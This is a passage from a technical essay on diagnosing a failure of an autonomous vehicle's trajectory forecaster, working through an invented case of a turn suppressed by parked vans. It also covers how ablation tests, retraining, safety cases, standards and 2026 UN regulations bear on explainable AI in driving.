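Next, the engineer reruns the vehicle's exact model on the logged inputs. It gives 0.02 again, as it should. A different number would mean that the log or the software version doesn't match what ran on the road, and the engineer would need to fix that before going further.

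The engineer then replaces the logged tracks with corrected ones, which an offline system produced using later sensor data. The total rises only to 0.03, so errors in the tracks explain little of the failure. If it had risen to 0.25, the cause would be in perception, and the engineer would look for a lost history like the one in Tempe or a wrongly measured heading. The offline system can also make mistakes, so the engineer compares its tracks with the video.

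The engineer checks the map in the same way. In this scene, the model's input includes the lane into the side street. If it had been missing, the engineer would have added it and rerun the model before considering any road user as the cause of the failed forecast.

### Attention as a list of suspects

The forecaster's candidate paths start from typical endpoints, as in MTR, so some of its queries represent a right turn even when that turn gets almost no probability. For each of the 22 other agents, the engineer averages the attention weights from those queries. A bus ahead of the car gets 0.41 and a cyclist near the kerb gets 0.19. Two vans parked at the entrance to the side street get 0.05 and 0.04, ranking sixth and ninth.

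The bus is a plausible cause, because a car behind a bus often just follows it. But the ranking only determines the order in which the engineer tests possible causes. Given the Tempe and Phoenix crashes, the engineer would also test the car's own history, although it has no weight in this plot.

### Removing and replacing the suspects

| Change to the input | Combined attention weight | Probability of the right turn |
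| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.02 |
| Remove the bus | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Remove the cyclist | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Remove the bus and the cyclist | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Remove the left van | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Remove the right van | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Remove both vans | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Remove two other parked vehicles at a similar distance | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Give the car the history of another car that slowed and turned right | | 0.03 |

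The bus, the most attended agent, is irrelevant to the missing turn. Removing it moves the ends of the straight-on paths 9 metres further along the road, so the model uses the bus to predict speed. An engineer who had relied on the attention plot might have collected thousands of training scenes containing buses and still not fixed the missing turn.

Another agent could still be masking the bus's influence, so the engineer also removes the bus together with each of the other 21 agents in turn. Removing any of these pairs leaves the total at or below 0.07. If removing the bus and the cyclist together had raised it to 0.25, both would again be possible causes.

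The two vans are parked on opposite sides of the side street, with a 4-metre gap between them that a car can easily drive through. Removing either van alone hardly changes the forecast, but removing both raises the probability of the turn from 0.02 to 0.27. Removing two other parked vehicles has almost no effect, so the rise doesn't come simply from having fewer vehicles in the scene.

The engineer suspects that the model treats the narrow gap as a closed street. To test this, the engineer makes a smaller edit, moving each van 1 metre outwards, partly onto the pavement. This widens the gap to 6 metres and raises the total to 0.19. If the total had stayed at 0.02, the width of the gap would be a poor explanation, and the engineer might next ask whether the model treats the vans as traffic waiting to leave the side street.

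Attention didn't save much work here. Testing all 22 agents and all 231 pairs takes 253 runs, or about 13 seconds at 50 milliseconds per run. A shortlist of the five most attended agents would have missed both vans. In a scene with 60 agents, testing all of the nearly half a million groups of four would take almost seven hours at the same speed. A shortlist is more useful there, but it can still leave out the cause.

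If no removal had changed the total, the engineer would next check the map and the training data, which might contain very few turns into streets like this one.

### Other training seeds

The engineer now repeats the main tests on four more models of the same design, trained on the same data from different seeds.

| Model | Right turn, original scene | Right turn, bus removed | Right turn, both vans removed |
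| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle's model | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Seed 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Seed 3 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Seed 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Seed 5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Three of the five models depend heavily on the vans, so the design and training data make this fault likely but not inevitable. The results from seeds 3 and 5 don't change the diagnosis for the vehicle's own model.

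If the other four models had all given the turn about 0.2 in the original scene, the fault would look like an accident of one training run. If all five had stayed near 0.02 even without the vans, the engineer would have to withdraw the explanation for the vehicle's own model too, because its 0.27 without the vans is the main evidence for that explanation. If the other four had stayed near 0.02 without the vans but the vehicle's model hadn't, that would suggest those four miss the turn for a different reason.

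### Similar scenes

A cause found in one scene could be a coincidence. Before looking at more data, the engineer writes down the hypothesis that the model gives too little probability to a turn when parked vehicles narrow the entrance to between 3 and 5 metres. The engineer then collects recordings of cars approaching such entrances, whether or not they turned in. Almost any forecaster would seem to underestimate turns if it were tested only on cars that turned.

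| | Narrowed entrance | Open entrance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes | 600 | 600 |
| Cars that turned in | 90 (15%) | 108 (18%) |
| Average probability the model gave to the turn | 4% | 17% |
| The same, after deleting the vehicles at the entrance | 14% | |
| Turns missing from the six paths | 52 of 90 | 9 of 108 |

The model's estimates are nearly right for open entrances but far too low for narrowed ones, and deleting the parked vehicles removes most of the difference. This supports the hypothesis well beyond the original scene.

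Two other results would have changed the diagnosis. If only 4% of the cars had turned into the narrowed streets, the model's low probability would have been correct on average, and the original failure would have been a rare event that the inputs gave no reason to expect. If deleting the parked vehicles had left the average at 4%, the cause would have been something else about these streets, such as their position or traffic speed.

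### Fixing and retesting

The engineer trains five new models with 5,000 added scenes of narrowed entrances, and five control models with 5,000 added ordinary scenes. On streets that appear in neither training set, the control models miss an average of 41% of the turns into narrowed entrances, ranging from 14% to 61%. The models trained with the narrowed-entrance scenes miss between 8% and 12%. If the control models had done just as well, the engineer could not attribute the improvement to the narrowed-entrance scenes.

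The repair could also have taught the models to predict turns into streets that really are closed. The engineer tests this at entrances blocked by barriers, where the average probability of a turn rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. A rise to 0.15 would count against the repair, since the vehicle might brake for turns that can't happen.

Finally, the engineer simulates the original drive with the new forecaster and the existing planner. The vehicle now slows 1.5 seconds earlier. If it had still braked late despite a good forecast, the planner would need fixing too. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software delayed braking for one second after it recognised the emergency.

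Companies sometimes do this much faster. Cruise released its fix two days after the bus crash, four days before it completed its investigation. Zoox took nine days from the Las Vegas collision to the last software update, including tests in simulation and on vehicles with a driver. Neither company reported in its filing how many similar scenes it tested, or whether it checked that the fix caused no new errors.

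The main test of a fix comes after release. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had updated the whole fleet by November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that in 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. The filing doesn't describe these incidents as forecasting errors, but a forecasting fix can fail in the same way. For the invented right turn, the engineer would keep counting how often vehicles brake hard for cars turning into narrow streets, and would reopen the diagnosis if the rate didn't fall.

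## What can explanations contribute to a safety case?

An engineer can learn a lot about one fault, such as the missed turn between the parked vans, by tracing and repairing it. An assessor deciding whether the vehicle may carry passengers also needs to know about the faults that remain, including those nobody has found yet. The developer addresses these faults in a safety case, and explanations of the forecaster can support some parts of it much better than others.

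### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim about one version of a system in stated conditions. The developer divides this claim into narrower ones until test results, analyses or records can support each. In the argument, the developer explains why the evidence supports the narrow claims and why those claims together support the broad one. According to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), the group's first guidelines for such arguments, in 2019, covered only the standard for malfunctions. In 2020, MISRA added a structured argument for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

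Take the claim that forecasting errors do not create unacceptable risk for a robotaxi on city streets at up to 50 km/h. With invented numbers, the case might look like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers have identified the kinds of forecast error that can cause harm | Hazard analysis, recorded failures, searches for new failures | A kind of error that nobody looked for |
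| A dangerous error occurs no more than once in 10,000 hours | Test drives and closed-loop simulation with the released software | Test routes that are easier than the real ones |
| Emergency braking prevents harm in 99% of those cases | Simulations that feed wrong forecasts to the planner | Errors that affect the emergency braking too |
| The company finds and repairs new kinds of error after release | Fleet monitoring, incident reports, retests | Incidents that never reach the engineers |

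The second and third claims together imply at most one harmful event per million hours, and the developer would still have to justify that rate as acceptable. A low minADE would be poor evidence for the second claim, because minADE is calculated without the mode probabilities.

Dividing the claim also makes it practical to test. If dangerous errors occur at random, once every $T$ hours on average, the chance of seeing none in $h$ hours is $e^{-h/T}$, which falls to 5% when $h$ is about $3T$. The developer needs about 30,000 hours without a dangerous error to support the second claim with 95% confidence. Testing directly for harmful events would take about 3 million hours.

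### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A forecaster that gives a turn too little probability hasn't malfunctioned in this sense, because it computes what its parameters specify. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) states that ISO 21448 requires a numerical acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard but does not define them for AI functions. The 10,000 hours in the table would be such a target, and the developer has to defend it.

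Developers who follow ISO 21448 also classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not, and try to reduce the number of unknown hazardous ones. The side street with a van parked on each side was one of these until the engineer found it. Explanations fit most naturally into this work, as a way of finding hazards.

UL 4600 centres on the safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes a safety case as a framework of claims, supported by evidence and reasoning, that covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the developer's processes. The standard also gives guidance on qualifying tools. If a developer offers an explanation program's output as evidence, an assessor could reasonably ask for evidence that the program works. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system, so a forecaster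 is relevant mainly through its effect on how the vehicle drives.

In their review, Kuznietsov and colleagues found no standard that explicitly addressed learned AI in automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 was still a draft then, and ISO published it in December 2024. It covers unsafe behaviour of AI components in road vehicles, whether caused by inadequate outputs or by faults. For a forecaster, that would include poor forecasts caused by too few training scenes with turns into narrow streets.

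None of these standards appears to make explaining a model's reasoning a general requirement for an acceptable safety case. ISO 22989, as quoted in *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction* (Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand, 2024), defines explainability as a system's property of expressing important factors behind a decision in a way that people can understand. This definition does not itself require explanations, but it does limit what counts as one. An attention plot that everyone understands would still fail to meet it if the highlighted road users had no influence on the forecast.

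### The law in late 2026

The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a United Nations forum adopted identical rules for automated driving systems under two treaties on 24 June 2026. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals.

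The rules under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, are not yet in force. Under the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the 62 parties have six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted and can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them (at least 13) object.

The rules under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, take effect through national law. Under the procedure described in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text, and a party that decides it can't must explain why in writing. Canada, for instance, needs domestic regulation before the rules bind anyone there, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

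The safety case is central to both sets of rules. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle-regulation documents. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026).

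The rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and they forbid systems that modify themselves by learning in real time, as Bennett Jones points out. The ban on real-time learning makes explanations easier to check because the forecaster stays fixed between releases, so engineers can test the same model that runs in the fleet. When a release includes retraining, they have to repeat the tests, because models that differ only in their training seed can base their forecasts on different road users.

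Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation No. 185 on test evidence. The manufacturer has to explain how it selected its scenarios and which metrics and targets it used to judge whether they cover the intended driving conditions. Assessors then look at simulation, track tests and road tests together. Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing it. None of the paragraphs it quotes requires an explanation of how a model reached its output.

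The European Union's type-approval regulation for automated driving systems similarly covers the manufacturer's safety management, criteria for judging whether its safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios and hazards, and the validation of simulation results.

The EU's AI Act reaches vehicles mostly through such sector laws. Okanovic and colleagues described this approach shortly before the Act was adopted in 2024, and the final text kept it. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include transparency and record-keeping. Those requirements do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles.

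The United States has no federal counterpart to these approvals because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may include a chapter on safety cases, according to an October 2026 document summarised on GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### Keeping data, reporting crashes and explaining models

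A company can meet a duty to record data or report a crash without knowing why its forecasting model made a particular prediction. Regulators can also ask for a root cause without asking how attention, or any other part of the network, produced that prediction.

The new UN rules require vehicles to record and store safety-relevant data. When a UN working party discussed such recorders in 2022, it agreed that their main purpose was to monitor safety and establish when the automated system was in control, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Liability was another possible use. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) also includes incident investigation among the purposes. To replay a forecast, however, an engineer needs the tracks, the map and the exact version of the model, not just a record of who was in control. A company that wants to trace failures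 should keep all three whether or not the law requires it.

Manufacturers' reporting duties concern events. EU rules specify which data from vehicles in use manufacturers must report to the approval authorities. In the United States, NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and manufacturers must file a recall report when they find a safety defect. A recall report can contain very little about causes. For example, Waymo's report on the towed pickup and Cruise's on the bus crash both listed the cause of the defect as not reported.

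None of these provisions appears to require an explanation of how a forecaster weighed its inputs. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but that right covers a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, which doesn't include a robotaxi's forecasts.

That could change for some systems. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. The concerns listed in the GlobalAutoRegs summary include limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the root cause of accidents. Japan suggested identifying the issues, then discussing possible requirements specific to such systems, and only then amending the rules. The group's deadline for draft amendments is January 2029.

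### Five roles and the evidence for each

Kuznietsov and colleagues sort the uses of explainable AI in driving into five roles. Each role would support a different statement in a safety case, so each needs different evidence. The examples and evidence in the table apply these roles to a forecaster.

| Role | Example | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable design | A gate that excludes distant agents | Proof that no other route lets their data through, and tests that the limit excludes nobody who matters |
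| Surrogate model | A small decision tree that imitates the forecaster | Agreement with the forecaster in the scenes that the claim covers, especially dangerous ones |
| Monitoring | An alarm when attention looks unusual | Detection and false-alarm rates in realistic driving, and a safe response to alarms |
| Auxiliary explanation | A plot of attention or Shapley values beside the forecast | Deletion tests against random and nearest-first orders |
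| Validation | A search for scenes in which parked vehicles suppress turns | More confirmed hazards than other searches find with the same effort |

Only interpretable design lets the model's structure support a claim without any sampling. A forecaster that computes positions from capped acceleration and curvature, for example, cannot produce a path that exceeds those caps. This guarantee is narrow because a physically possible path can still be a wrong forecast.

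A surrogate can look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a decision tree correctly predicts the forecaster's most probable manoeuvre in 99% of 10,000 scenes, and a pedestrian steps into the road in 100 of the 10,000. The tree could be wrong in all 100 and still reach 99%. A developer who then used the tree to argue that the forecaster handles pedestrians safely would be relying on a model that behaves differently from the one in the car. Even when the two models' predictions match, the tree may predict a stop because the car is braking, while the forecaster predicts one because of the pedestrian.

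An attention plot in a safety case is an auxiliary explanation. If someone cites it as proof, it needs the same supporting evidence as any other measurement.

### Finding a hazard and proving its absence

An explanation method can be wrong most of the time and still help find hazards. Suppose a method selects 200 recorded scenes in which parked vehicles seem to stop the forecaster from predicting a turn. The engineer deletes the vehicles in each scene, reruns the forecaster and confirms the effect in 30. The method was wrong in 85% of its selections, but if 200 scenes chosen at random contain only 4 such cases, it found more than seven times as many with the same number of tests. The mistakes take some computing time but don't enter the safety case, because the engineer discards every scene in which the deletion doesn't confirm the effect.

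A confirmed hazard can also improve the test plan. A developer who measures coverage by road type, speed and weather might test hundreds of side streets but none where parked vehicles narrow the entrance to between 3 and 5 metres. Coverage would look complete because nobody had thought to include entrance width. After the diagnosis, the developer can add it. This may be the most valuable thing an explanation can do under Regulation No. 185, even though none of the quoted provisions mentions explanations.

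The search can't show that no hazards remain. If the method selects nothing, the forecaster may be free of the fault, or the method may be unable to detect it. In the invented diagnosis, a shortlist of the five most attended agents left out both vans.

Suppose the developer claims that the forecaster ignores vehicles parked more than 30 metres away, citing their low attention weights. Low weights alone can't establish this. The developer also has to take new scenes in which these vehicles have low weights, delete the vehicles one at a time and together, and count how often the forecast changes by more than a stated tolerance. If the forecast never changes by more than the tolerance in 3,000 independent scenes, the developer can say with 95% confidence that such changes occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar scenes.

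Once deletion tests support the claim, the developer could leave the attention weights out of the safety case. The weights would add evidence only if they extended the result to scenes without deletion tests, and the developer would first have to show that they remain reliable in those scenes.

A forecaster that ignores every road user would also pass this test, so the safety case needs a second test that checks whether the forecaster reacts when a relevant vehicle or pedestrian appears.

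### Does a learned forecaster need explanations?

Kuznietsov and colleagues make the strongest case for explanations, calling explainable AI "an essential tool" for safe and trustworthy automated driving. They argue that such safety-critical systems can't rely fully on black boxes, which they consider impossible to certify at present. In their view, developers need insight into a model to debug it, and regulators need it to audit the model and establish responsibility after an accident. In a UN discussion recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), France's expert similarly described transparency as the basis for trust in AI.

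This conclusion follows partly from the requirements Kuznietsov and colleagues chose. They found no published requirements specific to AI in driving, so they took general ones from the European Commission's ethics guidelines and a US risk-management framework. Both list transparency, and the US framework also lists explainability by name. Methods that provide explainability will look essential if it is already a requirement, but that doesn't show that they make a vehicle safer. The arguments about debugging and accident investigation address safety more directly.

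The remark about certification is also out of date. Regulation No. 185 allows approval through a safety case and does not appear to require an explanation of the model's reasoning. Robotaxi companies in China and the United States were already running about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald. This shows what authorities accept, but it does not prove that the vehicles are safe.

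The industry associations CLEPA and OICA argued in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that existing UN vehicle regulations still worked for machine learning as manufacturers then used it. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the company's processes instead of technical requirements on the model. An audited management system would cover data, development, testing, changes and monitoring. Under both proposals, a manufacturer could make a safety case without explanations, though neither proposal rejects them outright.

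A good argument for this position is that passengers are harmed by what the vehicle does, and tests measure that directly. A forecaster whose reasoning nobody understands can still have a known error rate, and emergency braking that doesn't use the forecasts can limit the damage when they are wrong. After release, a company can watch for warning signs that don't depend on the model's internals. The European Commission presented tests of such signs, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, that used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832.

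Statistical testing works poorly for rare events and frequently updated software. The 30,000 hours in the example apply only to one version of the software, on roads like those in the test. The Dutch proposal partly aims to avoid new approvals when a model changes, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from training seeds. OICA's expert accepted in the 2022 discussion that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval also needs approval.

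Redundancy has a weakness that explanations can help to find. The example safety case multiplies a dangerous error every 10,000 hours by a 1% failure rate for emergency braking. Suppose one dangerous error in ten comes from a false track, such as a moving pedestrian whom perception reports as standing still, and the emergency braking uses the same track. It then fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the others:

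$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) \approx \frac{1}{92{,}000}$$

The harmful event now occurs about once in 92,000 hours, eleven times as often as the safety case claims. The simulations in the table wouldn't reveal this, because they feed wrong forecasts to the planner but leave the tracks correct. An engineer who replays failed forecasts with corrected tracks would find that some failures begin in perception, and could then ask what else depends on those tracks. The replay explains these failures without examining the model's internal computation.

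The two positions therefore differ less in engineering practice than in theory. A developer can support a claimed error rate without explaining the forecaster, and an attention map can't replace missing test hours. But a developer who can't trace failures to their causes will struggle to show that the list of hazards is reasonably complete, that the backup fails independently, or that a repair removed the cause. Developers can usually trace failures well enough for these purposes by replaying and editing the forecaster's inputs.

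### When an explanation persuades too well

A plausible explanation can make a reviewer more confident without making the forecaster any safer. A reviewer who sees a pedestrian highlighted in front of a stopping car may not think to ask for a deletion test.

Experiments in other fields suggest the risk is real. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

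Safety assessors have more time and training than these participants had, and their job is to look for mistakes. But they often see explanations that the developer has selected, and the usual evidence for attention in forecasters has been plots of a few convincing scenes.

An assessor can reduce the risk by choosing the scenes and asking for the deletion results before looking at the plots. The developer could also mix in plots from a copy of the forecaster with random parameters, without saying which are which. If the assessor finds the plots from the random copy equally convincing, the real plots should not raise confidence in the vehicle.
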